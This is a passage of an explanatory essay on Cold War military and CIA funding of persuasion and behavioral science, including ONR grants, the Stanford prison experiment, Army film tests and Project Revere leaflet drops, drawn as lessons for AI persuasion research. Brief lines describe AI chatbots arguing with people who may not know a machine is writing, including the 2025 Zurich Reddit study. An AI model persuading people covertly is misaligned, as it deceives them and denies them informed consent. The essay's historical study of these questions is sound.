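# Cold War Military Funding of Behavioral Science and Its Lessons for AI Persuasion Research

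## Why armed forces paid for behavioral science

From the 1940s to the early 1970s, the US armed forces and the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) paid for much of the American research on persuasion, morale and social control. A good deal of it appeared in ordinary academic journals, but some was secret, and some of the money reached researchers through organizations that hid its source. Several projects ended in scandal, and Congress, federal agencies and universities responded with rules, a few of which still govern research on people.

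Patronage is the funding of research by a body with its own interest in the subject, whether by grant, contract or hidden payment. A patron can influence research without dictating results. For example, a navy that pays for studies of how crews work together has a use for the findings, and its needs tend to affect which studies researchers take up.

Behavioral science is the postwar name for psychology, sociology, anthropology and related work that studies human conduct by measurement and experiment. Pooley (2016), in *A “Not Particularly Felicitous” Phrase*, traces the name's rapid spread to 1951, when the Ford Foundation, a very large private funder, chose it for its social science program. Donald Marquis, the psychologist who did much of the planning at Ford, wanted a label that hostile members of Congress could not confuse with "socialism". Researchers who hoped for Ford money soon adopted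 it, though nobody settled exactly what it covered.

### Psychologists in two world wars

The US military first hired psychologists in large numbers in World War I. The National Research Council, which had advised the federal government on science since 1916, ran a psychology committee with subcommittees on choosing men for special tasks, training and discipline, shell shock, and "Propaganda behind the German Lines". In May 1917 a group under the psychologist Robert Yerkes spent two weeks writing and trying out intelligence tests that examiners could give to many men at once. By the end of the war the Army had tested close to 2 million soldiers, according to Behavioral Scientist's *Psychologists Go to War*. The profession benefited from this work. The historian Joy Rohde, in an essay for the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, notes that universities opened new psychology programs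 after the armistice and that membership of the American Psychological Association nearly quadrupled in fifteen years.

World War II repeated this on a larger scale. By the end of 1940, psychologists were working across the Army and Navy on pilot selection, morale and psychological warfare, according to Brown Alumni Magazine's *Preparing for the Push-Button War* (2007). Psychological warfare is the older name for psychological operations, which are messages and actions meant to change what a foreign audience believes or does. Since 2010 the US military has mostly called them military information support operations (MISO).

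The War Department's Research Branch, led by the sociologist Samuel Stouffer, ran the biggest morale project. It conducted its first survey the day after the attack on Pearl Harbor and had questioned more than half a million soldiers by the end of the war, according to Princeton University's data catalog. Stouffer wanted to give commanders quick and accurate facts about what soldiers thought. John Clausen, who took part in the work, wrote in the Social Science Research Council's *The American Soldier 40 Years Later* that most of the roughly 200 surveys answered requests from senior commanders and that much of what they found had little scientific value. Some critics credit the Branch with only one major policy decision, the point system that set priorities for sending soldiers home. Clausen thought its findings also helped officers at other levels. Frederick Osborn, the general who oversaw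 the Branch, gave a good reason for an army to want such researchers. "The Army gave little weight to our personal opinions", he wrote, but it took them seriously when survey results supported them.

Other scholars studied the enemy. At the Office of Strategic Services, the CIA's forerunner, political scientists, anthropologists and historians wrote more than two thousand reports on foreign politics and peoples. Psychologists there and in other agencies examined the appeal of Nazism, Hitler's personality and German reactions to the war. Hoffman judges their results uneven in *American Psychologists and Wartime Research on Germany, 1941-1945*. The Research Branch also had an experimental section under the psychologist Carl Hovland. Several of its members returned to Yale after the war and built up persuasion research there, meaning studies of what changes people's attitudes, beliefs or behavior,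 and by how much.

### Why the military stayed on as patron

In 1945 a peacetime civilian funder for science looked likely. Vannevar Bush, who had directed the government's wartime research office, proposed one that year, but his report gave priority to the natural sciences and left the social sciences for later. Congress argued for five years before creating the National Science Foundation (NSF) in 1950. Solovey points out in *Social Science for What?* that the founding act never mentioned the social sciences and referred only vaguely to "other sciences". Rohde writes that until 1954 federal legislation all but prohibited the foundation from funding most social research.

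Whatever the exact force of the law, politics discouraged the NSF from funding social science. The physicist Harvey Brooks, who later sat on the foundation's governing board, recalled in a 1983 essay for the SSRC that many of the physical scientists who shaped the foundation feared an active social research program would provoke a backlash in Congress that might cost them their own budgets. In a 1954 report, the board set out criteria for the social science it could safely support: rigorous methods, importance for "national welfare and defense", and "convergence" toward the natural sciences. So even the civilian agency wanted a link to defense. In 1958 the social sciences received $600,000 of its $16.3 million research budget, less than 4 percent, according to figures from Solovey's history cited by Zampieri and Bortolini (2022) in *Finding Sociology in Its Funding?*. That year one board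 member called the social sciences "a source of trouble beyond anything released by Pandora", according to Social Science Space's *Timeline of US Government and Social/Behavioral Science Academic Funding* (2016).

The armed forces spent more on the social sciences than the National Science Foundation (NSF) did. The Office of Naval Research spent more than $17 million on psychology in its first decade. By the early 1960s the Defense Department was spending $15 million a year on the other social sciences, and by 1967 it was spending $40 million. The NSF's social science budget was $2.2 million in 1960 and only reached $15.3 million in 1969.

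These sums were small for the Pentagon, and in return it got knowledge it thought it needed for the Cold War, about foreign loyalties, guerrilla movements and how people abroad received American messages. It also gained goodwill. Navy admiral Julius Furer hoped that sponsored scholars would act as "ambassadors of national preparedness". Researchers learned to describe their interests in military terms. The Princeton psychologist Charles Bray argued that weapons existed only to persuade people elsewhere that they could not impose their will on the United States, which made war a subject for psychologists.

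Rohde thinks scholarship and security became closely tied because other government funds were lacking, not because of any natural affinity between them. That explains well why the Navy, rather than a civilian agency, paid for so much psychology, but it is less helpful in explaining why so few of the people involved objected at first. Conviction also mattered. Talcott Parsons, a leading Harvard sociologist, came out of the war certain that social science had been an underrated weapon, as the political scientist Michael Desch describes in the SSRC's *Early Cold War Research and the Enduring Relevance Question*. Parsons still wanted scholars to keep to basic research, partly because he expected policy work to attract outside pressure. Pooley finds opportunism, real excitement and Cold War resolve mixed together in the same people, which seems about right.

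Civilian funding for behavioral science is shrinking again. The NSF's directorate for the social, behavioral and economic sciences ordinarily pays for more than 60 percent of US social and psychological research, according to McMurray's *Future remains uncertain for U.S. federal funding of behavioral, cognitive science* (2026). Its programs had $216 million in fiscal 2024, and the president's request for fiscal 2027 gives them nothing, according to Pirtle's *Design Choices for the Future of Social and Behavioral Sciences at NSF* (2026). Widder calculates in *TIP Was Sold as an Addition* (2026) that NSF social science funding had already fallen 40 percent between fiscal 2024 and fiscal 2026. If the directorate closes, more researchers will have to look for sponsors with interests of their own, much as their predecessors did around 1950.

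### Grants, contracts and hidden payments

Military and intelligence money reached researchers in three main ways.

- With an open grant, the sponsor gives its name, the researcher proposes the topic, and the results go into journals. The Office of Naval Research supported university psychologists in this way.
- With an applied contract, the sponsor brings a problem and pays for work on it. The Army contracted with American University in Washington to run the Special Operations Research Office, which studied psychological warfare and counterinsurgency.
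- With a hidden payment, the sponsor conceals itself, sometimes even from the researcher. The CIA sent money to university scientists through the Society for the Investigation of Human Ecology, a funding front, meaning an organization that looks independent but passes on money from a hidden sponsor.

Grants and contracts were often hard to tell apart. The historian Paul Edwards, whom Rohde quotes, calls much grant writing "make-believe", in which applicants professed an interest in the armed forces' needs to win money. Military sponsors seldom needed to direct the details. They pointed researchers toward a general problem area, and the two sides adjusted to each other. Scholars could therefore truthfully say that nobody had told them what to find, even though research as a whole moved toward what the military wanted to know.

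### One finding, two uses

Dual-use research produces results that can serve both helpful and harmful ends. Much persuasion research is dual-use, and public warnings are a simple example. A good hurricane forecast saves lives only if people receive, understand, trust and act on the warning. Pirtle lists studies of these steps among the work the NSF has supported.

Suppose a trial sends two versions of a flood warning to similar groups of households. The usual version gets 40 percent of them to leave, and a version that names the local fire chief and gives a precise deadline gets 46 percent to leave. The new wording has an effect of 6 percentage points. A percentage-point effect is the average shift compared with a control group. It can be a change in the share of people who do something, as here, or a change on a scale from 0 to 100, such as a survey rating of how strongly people support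 a policy.

The research that now helps the emergency office write better warnings could also help a propagandist fill the roads with frightened civilians ahead of an advancing army. Conversely, wartime studies of foreign morale, which the US used for its own propaganda, later helped to establish communications as an academic field. The motive behind a study is therefore a poor guide to its eventual use. Keeping armies out of the funding would change who chooses the questions and who sees the answers first, but it would not remove the problem.

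AI persuasion, the newest form of this subject, is an attempt by an AI system, usually a chatbot or generated text, to change a person's attitudes, beliefs or behavior. In a typical experiment, people rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, some of them talk with a chatbot that argues for one side, and then everyone rates the statement again. The results matter to health agencies, political campaigns, armed forces and the companies that sell the chatbots, all of which are possible funders. A company that pays for such a study may also own the system under test, which would give it control over both the instrument and the budget. Participants may not know that a machine is writing to them. US rules on human subjects mostly apply to federally funded research, so a company's private tests can fall outside them.

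### Five questions

The Cold War cases differ a good deal from one another, and from anything involving a chatbot. Five questions make them comparable.

Who paid? The name on the check is only a start, since a funding front can stand between the patron and the laboratory.

Brooks argued that sponsorship affects the content of social science more than that of natural science, because ideas about society already carry political assumptions. In international relations, the questions scholars studied changed with their sponsors. Between the world wars, foundations supported scholars who looked for the obstacles to world peace. In the 1950s and 1960s, scholars at the military's research institutes instead studied how the United States could use the threat of force to its advantage. Peace research was short of money, and its questions became marginal in the field.

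It matters whether the researchers, their universities, the public and, above all, the people under study knew about military or intelligence involvement. Informed consent is a person's agreement to take part after being told what the research involves. Someone can consent to filling in a questionnaire without knowing that an intelligence agency will read it.

A scandal shows that something went wrong with how a project was conducted or sponsored, but it doesn't show whether the methods worked. A technique with a sinister reputation may have had a tiny effect, or none that anyone measured.

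Some scandals led to a new law, others to a committee and a statement of principles. Two terms come up often. An institutional review board (IRB) is a US committee that must approve covered research on people before it begins; other countries call theirs ethics committees. The Common Rule is the shared US federal regulation on research with human subjects. Agencies adopted it in 1991, and a revised version took effect in 2018.

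### Timeline, 1942 to 2026

- 1942: The Army's Research Branch begins to publish its survey results for officers in *What the Soldier Thinks*.
- 1946: Congress creates the Office of Naval Research. The Army Air Forces set up RAND, a research organization that later advises on nuclear strategy and psychological warfare.
- 1950: Congress creates the National Science Foundation.
- 1955: The Society for the Investigation of Human Ecology begins its work as a front for the CIA.
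- 1964–65: The Army starts Project Camelot, a study of the causes of revolution, and the defense secretary cancels it after protests in Latin America.
- 1969: Congress cuts military spending on social research and passes the Mansfield Amendment, which limits the Pentagon to research with a direct military purpose.
- 1974: The National Research Act makes review boards a legal requirement for much federally funded research on people.
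- 1977: Senate hearings examine the CIA's secret research on behavior.
- 1991: Federal agencies adopt the Common Rule.
- 2008: Defense Secretary Robert Gates announces the Minerva Initiative, which again offers Pentagon money to university social scientists.
- 2018: The revised Common Rule takes effect.
- 2025: Reddit users learn that University of Zurich researchers have been testing AI-written arguments on them.
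- 2026: The White House asks Congress for no money for the NSF's social science programs. In November, researchers and faculty sue to stop the foundation from closing the directorate, as Spitalniak (2026), in *Researchers and faculty sue NSF over axing of its social science unit*, reports.

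## The Office of Naval Research and postwar psychology

The Office of Naval Research (ONR) supported psychologists through open grants. It funded basic research that might eventually help the Navy develop weapons, and it seldom needed to give researchers orders. Even so, psychology at American universities in the 1950s leaned toward subjects that interested the armed forces, and historians still disagree about how much the funding caused this.

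### The scale of the money

John Darley, a University of Minnesota psychologist who reviewed the program in 1957, put ONR's spending on psychology in its first decade at more than $17 million. According to Rohde's essay for the Stimson Center, Darley's review credited the money with projects at over 120 universities, more than 800 peer-reviewed articles and sixty books. That is about $1.7 million a year, nearly three times what the National Science Foundation spent on all the social sciences in 1958, and roughly $20,000 per publication. The American Psychological Association gave ONR a "Certificate of Appreciation" for its contributions to the field. However, ONR had funded Darley's own laboratory, so the review was not disinterested, and the publication count doesn't measure how much of this work would have appeared without ONR's money.

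The Defense Department also spent far more on the social sciences other than psychology than those fields had ever received before. This spending rose from $15 million a year in the early 1960s to $40 million in 1967. Even the earlier figure was more than the armed forces' entire research and development budget before World War II.

ONR mattered so much partly because there were few other sources of research money. An essay in the online magazine Berfrois cites estimates that ONR supplied more than three-quarters of all federal money for scientific research in the late 1940s and early 1950s. Such estimates need some caution, since Hauptmann (2009), in *The Constitution of Behavioralism*, notes wide disagreement about how much the government spent on social science just after the war, and even about what counts as government spending. It is safer to say that a psychologist who needed outside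 money in 1950 had few options besides the armed forces and a handful of private foundations.

### How an open grant moves a field

The process starts when an agency names a broad problem area. ONR might express interest in leadership, aggression, or how crews hold together under strain. The agency doesn't specify a hypothesis or a result.

Scholars then describe their interests in terms that suit the funder. A psychologist who wants to know how friends come to share opinions might apply to the Navy to study how a submarine crew settles disagreements. The experiment, with five students around a table, may be identical either way. Civilian agencies did this too. Harvey Brooks recalled in the SSRC essay that the National Science Foundation presented its latest basic research to Congress every year in terms of possible military uses, often with far-fetched arguments.

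Scholars also recast their patrons' problems as questions for their own disciplines. Lucian Pye, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), told an audience of security officials that the problems they called counterinsurgency were really fundamental social science questions about how people build a modern nation-state.

The historian Paul Edwards calls this relationship "mutual orientation", a term from his argument in *Infrastructure and Modernity* (2003) about the scale at which people look at technology and institutions. Because the two sides adjust to each other, neither has to use deceit or coercion. A scholar looking at a single project can sincerely see free inquiry, while someone looking at hundreds of projects and the institutions that paid for them sees research that served military interests. Both descriptions can be accurate, which is why defenders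 and critics of military funding often talked past each other.

A contract pays for a laboratory's assistants and equipment, and doctoral students tend to write dissertations on whatever the laboratory is already doing. Later they take jobs elsewhere and teach it. Brooks describes something similar at RAND, the Air Force's research organization, which took in many young economists and other social scientists. Its alumni moved into key positions in university economics departments, and the quantitative methods they had used on weapons problems spread into the social sciences. Brooks links this spread to the large experiments of the 1970s that tested how a guaranteed income affected people's willingness to work, though no one at the Pentagon had asked for them.

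In 1952, five years before the admiring review, Darley wrote that contract money drew psychologists' work toward whatever the armed forces cared about. Psychologists found the money too tempting to turn down, like Ado Annie, the girl in the musical *Oklahoma!* who "cain't say no". This is one person's testimony, but it carries some weight because Darley had no obvious reason to criticize a program that paid for the Minnesota laboratory.

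Small-group research, one of the funded subjects, studies how a handful of people cooperate, choose leaders and pressure one another to conform. Rohde lists it, along with human factors research (the study of how to fit machines to the people who operate them), among the specialties that psychologists developed while working on wartime military problems, and it shaped psychology for decades afterwards. The Navy's interest is easy to understand, since sailors live and work in small groups they cannot leave. The subject also appealed to psychologists because it suited the laboratory, produced numerical data and could be studied with undergraduates.

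Research can shrink for lack of funding even when nobody forbids it. The new sponsors of international relations left peace research short of money, for example. Between the wars, dozens of scholars had worked on it, including the legal scholar Quincy Wright at the University of Chicago, the anthropologist Fay Cooper-Cole and the economist Jacob Viner. They studied the histories of wars, and the values and public opinion of different nations. Their work fed into a project on international "Tensions" at UNESCO, the United Nations' educational and cultural agency, which hoped to teach tolerance across cultures. By the 1960s, models of nuclear escalation and assessments of how best to put down insurgencies had replaced peace research, which many scholars dismissed as idealistic.

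Comparing these two fields is useful, but it can't isolate the effect of funding. The Cold War would have made talk of world community sound naive to many people regardless of who funded the research, and small-group studies were cheaper and quicker than studies of why nations fight. Funding probably explains part of the difference in how the two fields fared, but nobody has measured how much.

When a type of research attracts few grants, universities can end up hiring fewer people who do it. The clearest example in Hauptmann's paper involves the Ford Foundation rather than the Navy. In the late 1950s, Stanford's political science department hired Mulford Sibley, a theorist and outspoken pacifist. The provost, Frederick Terman, had wanted someone who studied political behavior by survey and measurement, the kind of scholar the Ford Foundation liked to support. Sibley was popular with the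 department, but Terman saw him as a financial loss because a traditional theorist was unlikely to win outside grants. The university later denied Sibley tenure, although the Ford Foundation had not asked it to.

### The Stanford Prison Experiment

One of psychology's most famous studies, the Stanford prison experiment, came out of an ONR contract. In the summer of 1971, Philip Zimbardo and two graduate assistants, Craig Haney and Curtis Banks, built a mock prison in a basement corridor of Stanford's psychology building. Their technical report, *Interpersonal Dynamics in a Simulated Prison* (Haney, Banks and Zimbardo, 1972), lists the Office of Naval Research as sponsor under contract N00014-67-A-0112-0041. The report was unclassified and available to anyone.

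The team advertised in newspapers for male volunteers at $15 a day. From the 75 men who replied, they chose the 24 who seemed most stable and mature. They assigned each at random to be a guard or a prisoner. Prisoners lived in the corridor around the clock, three to a cell, while guards worked eight-hour shifts. Solitary confinement was an unlit closet two feet square and seven feet high. The volunteers had signed on for up to two weeks, but the researchers ended the study in less than one. Haney and colleagues report that half of the ten prisoners broke down badly enough to need early release, and that at least a third of the eleven guards became far more aggressive and dehumanizing than anyone would normally expect in a simulation.

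The Office of Naval Research officially explained its interest in the study in its own magazine, *Naval Research Reviews*, which published an article by the three researchers in 1973. In their introduction, the editors described the study as part of a larger project on the psychology of human aggression. They claimed that the Navy and Marine Corps had a "direct interest" in it because similar forces might cause conflict in naval prisons. More important, they wrote, the study identified conditions likely to cause unrest when men live at close quarters for a long time, and it could help the Navy design better training.

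The Navy's magazine introduced the article as a contribution to naval training, but the article attacks civilian prisons and hardly mentions ships or sailors. It opens with Dostoevsky in Siberia, then turns to the American penal system, which the authors call a failure on practical and humanitarian grounds, with reoffending rates of 75 percent or more. They argue that people blame prison violence on bad guards or bad inmates to avoid changing the institution. The technical report lists "prison reform" among its keywords.

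That comes close to Edwards's "make-believe", except that the patron supplied much of it. This may be partly because the Pentagon had needed a direct military purpose for its research since the Mansfield Amendment of 1969, which gave the agency good reason to state one for a study like Zimbardo's. The *Frequently Asked Questions* on the Stanford Prison Experiment's website describes the grant more loosely, as money "to study antisocial behavior". The same contract also paid for further writing on the subject, including Haney and Zimbardo (1974), in *Socialization Into Criminality*.

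Zimbardo's case is decent evidence that a scholar could take Navy money and pursue a personal agenda, including one that embarrassed the government. It is poor evidence about whether funding steered research, because nobody knows what he would have studied without the grant. The Navy's interest also does not make the findings sound. Zimbardo both led the research and acted as the prison's superintendent, and he briefed the guards the day before the prisoners arrived. Later archival work and a controlled replication have cast doubt on how spontaneous the guards' cruelty was, according to Simply Psychology's *Zimbardo Stanford Prison Experiment*.

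### Steering or support?

Paul Forman, a historian of physics, argued that military funding had a "distorting" effect on what American scientists chose to study. Others have made similar arguments about the social sciences, including Christopher Simpson on communication research. Audra Wolfe defends "Cold War social science" as a useful historical category. She argues that the period's science differed from that of other times because political leaders credited it with "nearly superhuman" powers. Schrader, in *Critically Rethinking Cold War Social Science*, agrees that the term is useful, but for different reasons.

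Isaac (2007), in *The Human Sciences in Cold War America*, objects that many of these histories make "moralistic, and sometimes tendentious" claims about the state and the universities. Isaac wants historians to connect postwar research with work in the same disciplines between the wars and around 1900, so that the Cold War no longer seems to explain everything. In a talk described in the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *disaggregate disaggregate*, David Engerman repeatedly advised breaking the funding down and looking at particular grants. Part of the audience, tired of seeing the Cold War in everything, welcomed this. Others feared that enough detailed case studies would make any general statement about the period impossible.

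Isaac is right to warn against inferring a scholar's beliefs from their funding. The warning is weaker against the claim that money changed the mix of subjects studied, because the mix can change without anyone changing their mind. Suppose a department has ten psychologists who each publish one paper a year, four on small groups and six on other subjects. If the Navy funds the four and they double their output, group research rises from 4 of 10 papers (40 percent) to 8 of 14 (57 percent), while everyone is still doing the research they always wanted to do. If two of the other six also switch to group research to get the money, and double their output too, the share rises to 12 of 16 (75 percent). The first change reflects support and the second adds steering, but a historian who only counts journal articles can't tell them apart.

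Hauptmann sensibly expects historians to show how a funder's aims affected scholars' work, because a resemblance between the two doesn't prove influence.

Hauptmann's evidence suggests that the Ford Foundation, a private funder, steered research more firmly than the Navy did. Ford's behavioral sciences program gave out about $24 million between 1951 and 1957, more than ONR spent on psychology in its whole first decade. Its early grants to universities were unsolicited. Letters show that Ford officials approached university presidents and later complained when campuses spent the money on ordinary expenses. The University of California at Berkeley received $300,000 in 1950 and left it untouched for eight years, which suggests that its researchers had not been eager to do the work. Stanford moved much faster because its administrators wanted the grants.

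The Ford Foundation's funding also makes the Navy's influence harder to isolate. A psychologist who took up measurement in 1953 might have hoped to attract money from either funder, and the two had some ties. Donald Marquis, the psychologist who helped plan Ford's program, had earlier headed the committee that coordinated military spending on social research.

A convincing case about ONR's influence would need evidence that nobody seems to have assembled. Early drafts of proposals would show what applicants wanted to do before they thought about the Navy. Rejected applications would show which questions went unfunded and whether the applicants then dropped them. Historians could also compare psychologists who had similar interests in 1946 but differed in whether they won contracts. They would also need to check whether the research began before the funding. Some political scientists were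 studying political behavior in the 1920s and 1930s, long before Ford paid for it, so Ford can't have invented the subject, although it may well have determined how far it spread.

What happened after funding ended is another, imperfect test of whether patrons steered research. Behavioral science carried on after Ford closed its program in 1957, and Bernard Berelson, the program's director, thought this showed that scholars had a genuine need for the idea. But Ford had also paid for institutes and training that outlasted the program, so the field could have survived even if Ford had steered it. Topics that scholars dropped as soon as a patron left would be more telling, and the collapse of the Pentagon's social research budget after 1969 is a good place to look for them.

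## Army film experiments and Project Revere's leaflet drops

The Navy paid for psychology in general and expected some of it to prove useful. The Army and the Air Force also paid for direct tests of persuasion. During World War II, Army psychologists measured whether the Army's own films changed what soldiers knew, thought and wanted to do. From 1951 to 1953, the Air Force paid sociologists to drop leaflets on American towns and trace how the messages spread. Both projects influenced the new field of communication research, and scholars still disagree about how much it owes to its military sponsors.

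### Testing the "Why We Fight" films

Early in 1942 General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, asked the Hollywood director Frank Capra for films that would explain the war to recruits. Capra made seven, each about 50 minutes long, under the title *Why We Fight*. Marshall's office wanted the films to strengthen soldiers' belief in the cause, their trust in the Allies and their resentment of the enemy. The Army assumed that men who learned the facts would adopt these attitudes.

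The main study by Carl Hovland's experimental section in the Research Branch tested the film *The Battle of Britain* on 4,200 men, according to *Milestones in Mass Communication Research* (Lowery and De Fleur, 1983). At one camp, 2,100 soldiers filled in a questionnaire, half of them saw the film, and all of them answered a second questionnaire a week after the showing. The team repeated this with 900 men at another camp. Another 1,200 men answered only one questionnaire, after half of them had seen the film. The researchers assigned whole companies to see the film or not, and paired companies whose men were similar in age, home region and Army test scores.

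The men who did not see the film were the control group. Any newspaper story that changed soldiers' views of Britain should have affected both groups, so the difference between the groups estimates the film's effect. The table shows the share of each group that gave the answer the film supported or the Army wanted.

| Question | Control group | Film group | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
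| Fact: why German bombers failed to destroy British planes on the ground | 21% | 78% | 57 |
| Interpretation: the bombing of Britain was an attempt to invade and conquer it | 43% | 58% | 15 |
| Interpretation: determined British resistance stopped the invasion | 48% | 70% | 22 |
| Motivation: would rather join the fighting overseas | 38% | 41% | 3 |
| Motivation: unconditional surrender is important | 60% | 62% | 2 |

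Lowery and De Fleur assume that chance could easily produce differences of less than 6 points, and by that standard the film had no detectable effect on motivation. They also found no detectable effect on general attitudes to the British, although answers to one of those questions shifted by 7 points, which is above their threshold. The other *Why We Fight* films that Hovland's team studied had similar results.

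The soldiers' distrust of propaganda does not seem to explain this. Few disliked the films, and only 2 percent thought *The Battle of Britain* gave a false picture. In one part of the study, 27 percent wrote that its purpose was to raise morale or make them want to fight, but they still tended to like it. Hovland's team suspected that many recruits had already absorbed the film's attitudes from civilian newsreels. The team also thought a man's willingness to fight depended on his family, his fear of injury and other things a film could hardly change. The data did not settle whether these explanations were right.

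Some companies answered their second questionnaire nine weeks after the film, while others answered it after one week. The men tested at nine weeks remembered only about half as many facts as those tested at one week, yet the film's effect on them was larger on more than half of 15 opinion questions. Hovland's team called this a "sleeper effect". Their best clue to its cause was that the delayed changes appeared mainly in men who already leaned toward the opinion in question.

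The researchers told the soldiers that the questionnaire was a general opinion survey and added unrelated questions to hide its purpose. They promised anonymity and kept officers out of the room, but then matched each man's two questionnaires by his handwriting and personal details. They did not need volunteers. Lowery and De Fleur remark that such deception might raise ethical questions today but was no problem for the Army then.

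### One side or both

In 1945, with Germany close to defeat, the War Department feared that soldiers would expect to go home soon. It wanted them to believe that the war against Japan would last at least two more years. Hovland's team used the problem to test whether a speaker should mention the other side's arguments, an old question in rhetoric.

The researchers first interviewed 200 men to learn why some expected a short war. They then prepared two radio talks. One gave about 15 minutes of arguments that the war would be long. The other contained the same material plus four minutes of opposing arguments, with replies. The experiment involved 625 men in 24 platoons, including a control group that heard neither talk.

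Before the talks, 37 percent of the one-sided group and 38 percent of the two-sided group expected the war to last more than a year and a half. A week later, 59 percent of each group did. In the control group, the share fell from 36 to 34 percent. The effect of the one-sided talk was therefore (59 − 37) − (34 − 36) = 24 percentage points, and that of the two-sided talk was 23.

This near tie hid large differences between groups of listeners. Among men who had expected a short war, 48 percent raised their estimates after the two-sided talk and 36 percent after the one-sided talk. Among men who already expected a long war, the one-sided talk worked better, with 52 percent raising their estimates. Lowery and De Fleur give 23 percent for the two-sided talk, but they also put the gap at 19 points, which would make it 33 percent.

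Which talk worked better also depended on schooling. Of the men who had reached high school, 49 percent changed their estimates after the two-sided talk and 35 percent after the one-sided talk. Of the men with only grade school, 31 percent changed their estimates after the two-sided talk and 46 percent after the one-sided talk. Hearing the other side may even have made men with little schooling doubt the message when they already agreed with it.

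The forecast in both talks was wrong, since Japan surrendered in August 1945. That did not affect the experiment, which measured only how many men the talks persuaded.

Most requests to Hovland's section were narrower. War Department agencies kept asking whether one medium taught better than another. In one comparison, men who saw a film on map reading scored 46.6 percent on a test, against 48.2 percent for men who saw still pictures with a lecture and 39.5 percent for men who saw neither. A 1949 summary from the Social Science Research Council explains that such comparisons were less useful than they looked because testing one film and one set of slides reveals little about films and slides in general, just as testing one soldier reveals little about soldiers in general. Experiments that varied a single feature of a message, such as the number of sides it presented, gave the Army better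 practical advice because their results applied more widely.

### Hovland's program at Yale

Hovland took this approach back to Yale, where the program on attitude change studied one factor at a time, including the speaker's credibility, the strength of fear appeals and the audience's intelligence. Hovland wrote the program's best-known early book in 1953 with Harold Kelley and Irving Janis, who had been on the wartime team.

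Private foundations paid for much of this later work. The Carnegie Corporation and a committee of trustees associated with the Army and Navy financed the volumes that reported the wartime research, including Hovland's *Experiments on Mass Communication* in 1949. According to *Mass media effects*, a set of University of Lethbridge lecture notes, the Rockefeller Foundation gave Hovland's persuasion studies at Yale a $370,000 grant. Lecture notes are weak evidence for an exact sum, but if the figure is about right, the grant was slightly more than the Air Force spent on Project Revere.

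The Army's experiment soon appeared in textbooks. *The Process and Effects of Mass Communication* (Schramm, 1960), a reader for students, reprinted the study of one-sided and two-sided talks alongside a study by Hovland and Walter Weiss on source credibility.

### Coffee in Issaquah

American forces dropped about three billion leaflets in World War II and billions more in Korea, but knew very little about who read them. Nobody could run a controlled experiment on an enemy population, so the Air Force looked for a contractor to study leaflets at home and chose a group at the University of Washington under the sociologist Stuart Dodd. Accounts put the budget at $300,000 to $330,000 over about three years. Simpson's *Science of Coercion* ranks the project among the largest single investments in communication studies in the decade after World War II.

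The researchers wanted to know how many people would find a leaflet and how far its message would then travel by word of mouth. In several early trials, people did not pass messages on, so the team looked for a place and a reward that would get them to do it.

In July 1951, Project Revere ran an experiment in Issaquah, a town of about 1,000 people in western Washington. A coffee company agreed to supply several hundred pounds of coffee in return for the publicity. Interviewers posing as its representatives called on 17 percent of households, gave each a pound of coffee and taught the householder a slogan, "Gold Shield Coffee; Good as Gold!" They promised to return and give a free pound to every household that knew the slogan. A light plane then dropped 30,000 leaflets over the town, announcing that one housewife in five already knew the slogan.

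When the interviewers came back, 84 percent of the people they questioned could give a recognizable version of the slogan. Some stopped the interviewers in the street to claim their coffee. The team reconstructed 92 chains of people who had passed the slogan along, most with only two stages.

The slogan was only six words long, but it got shorter with each retelling. People often dropped the brand name, and even the word "coffee", while keeping "Good as Gold". Some changed it to "better than gold" or "pot of gold". Others gave a rival brand's slogan, and several insisted they had heard the slogan on the radio, where it had never run. De Fleur, who worked on Revere as a young sociologist, concluded that people who got a message secondhand were likely to get it wrong, so a sender needed to put leaflets directly into people's hands.

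The Issaquah experiment is a good test of how a message changes, but it is a poor guide to how far messages normally spread because the 84 percent figure reflects a generous reward. The reward was coffee, which was especially welcome because its price had just gone up.

### Salt Lake City and the eight towns

On July 26, 1951, an Air Force C-47 dropped 55,000 bright yellow, postage-paid postcards on two residential districts of Salt Lake City, half in the early hours and half twelve hours later. Recipients were to write how they had come across the card and what they would do if it were an enemy leaflet warning of an atomic attack that day. People answered that they would go to the cellar, crawl under the bed or, in one case, "Pray a lot". According to *Project Revere*, a history by Friedman, a retired sergeant major who has long written about leaflets, 3,940 cards came back.

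The 7.2 percent return rate is the share of leaflets mailed back, which differs from the share of people who responded. Children climbed trees and drainpipes to collect the cards, and one nine-year-old gathered about 50 and sold them for a penny each. Forty-nine of those could go unmailed even if every buyer was willing to answer, so the researchers also interviewed residents in person and by telephone. The day and night drops had about the same return rate.

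In its most careful experiment, Dodd's team tried to find out how many leaflets the Air Force needed to drop. The team chose eight similar towns in western Washington, with populations from 1,015 to 1,800, and doubled the number of leaflets per person from one town to the next. Three days after each drop, interviewers visited every other household and recorded whether people could say what was on the leaflet.

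| Leaflets per person | Knew the message | Predicted by the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 25.2% | 25.2% |
| 1/2 | 37.4% | 34.0% |
| 1 | 30.1% | 42.9% |
| 2 | 44.1% | 51.7% |
| 4 | 63.4% | 60.6% |
| 8 | 71.8% | 69.4% |
| 16 | 82.4% | 78.3% |
| 32 | 87.9% | 87.1% |

The formula came from nineteenth-century research on the senses, which held that equal increases in sensation require ever larger increases in the strength of a stimulus. The researchers wrote it as p = a log₂ r + b, where p is the percentage of people who know the message and r is the number of leaflets per person. For these towns it is roughly p = 43 + 8.8 log₂ r, so each doubling of leaflets adds about 9 percentage points. Going from one leaflet per person to two therefore adds as much as going from 16 to 32.

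A standard test of fit narrowly failed to reject the formula relating leaflets per person to the share of people who knew the message (p = 0.07). Only one town was tested at each leaflet level, so differences between towns could be mistaken for effects of the leaflets. A smaller share of people knew the message in the town with one leaflet per person than in the town with half a leaflet per person. An earlier trial with 16 leaflets per person had also reached only 55 percent, but it counted people who knew the message by the end of the first day. The formula can hold only over a middle range, because it predicts that everyone will know the message at about 90 leaflets per person.

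Children were the best carriers of the leaflets, taking them home and prompting adults to discuss them. According to Friedman's summary, the project's nontechnical report recommended that military leaflets be designed to tempt children to pick them up, because governments that punished people for reading leaflets tended to be more lenient with children. The same finding would help a civil defense office reach families in an emergency, but using it in an occupied country would put children at risk to reach their parents.

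### Money, science and patriotism

In another trial, the team dropped leaflets on four matched communities, giving people in each a different reason to pass handbills along. The leaflets offered a dollar in one community and appealed to civil defense, science or patriotism in the others. The patriotic appeal urged people to "be a modern Paul Revere", after the rider who warned Massachusetts colonists of approaching British troops in 1775.

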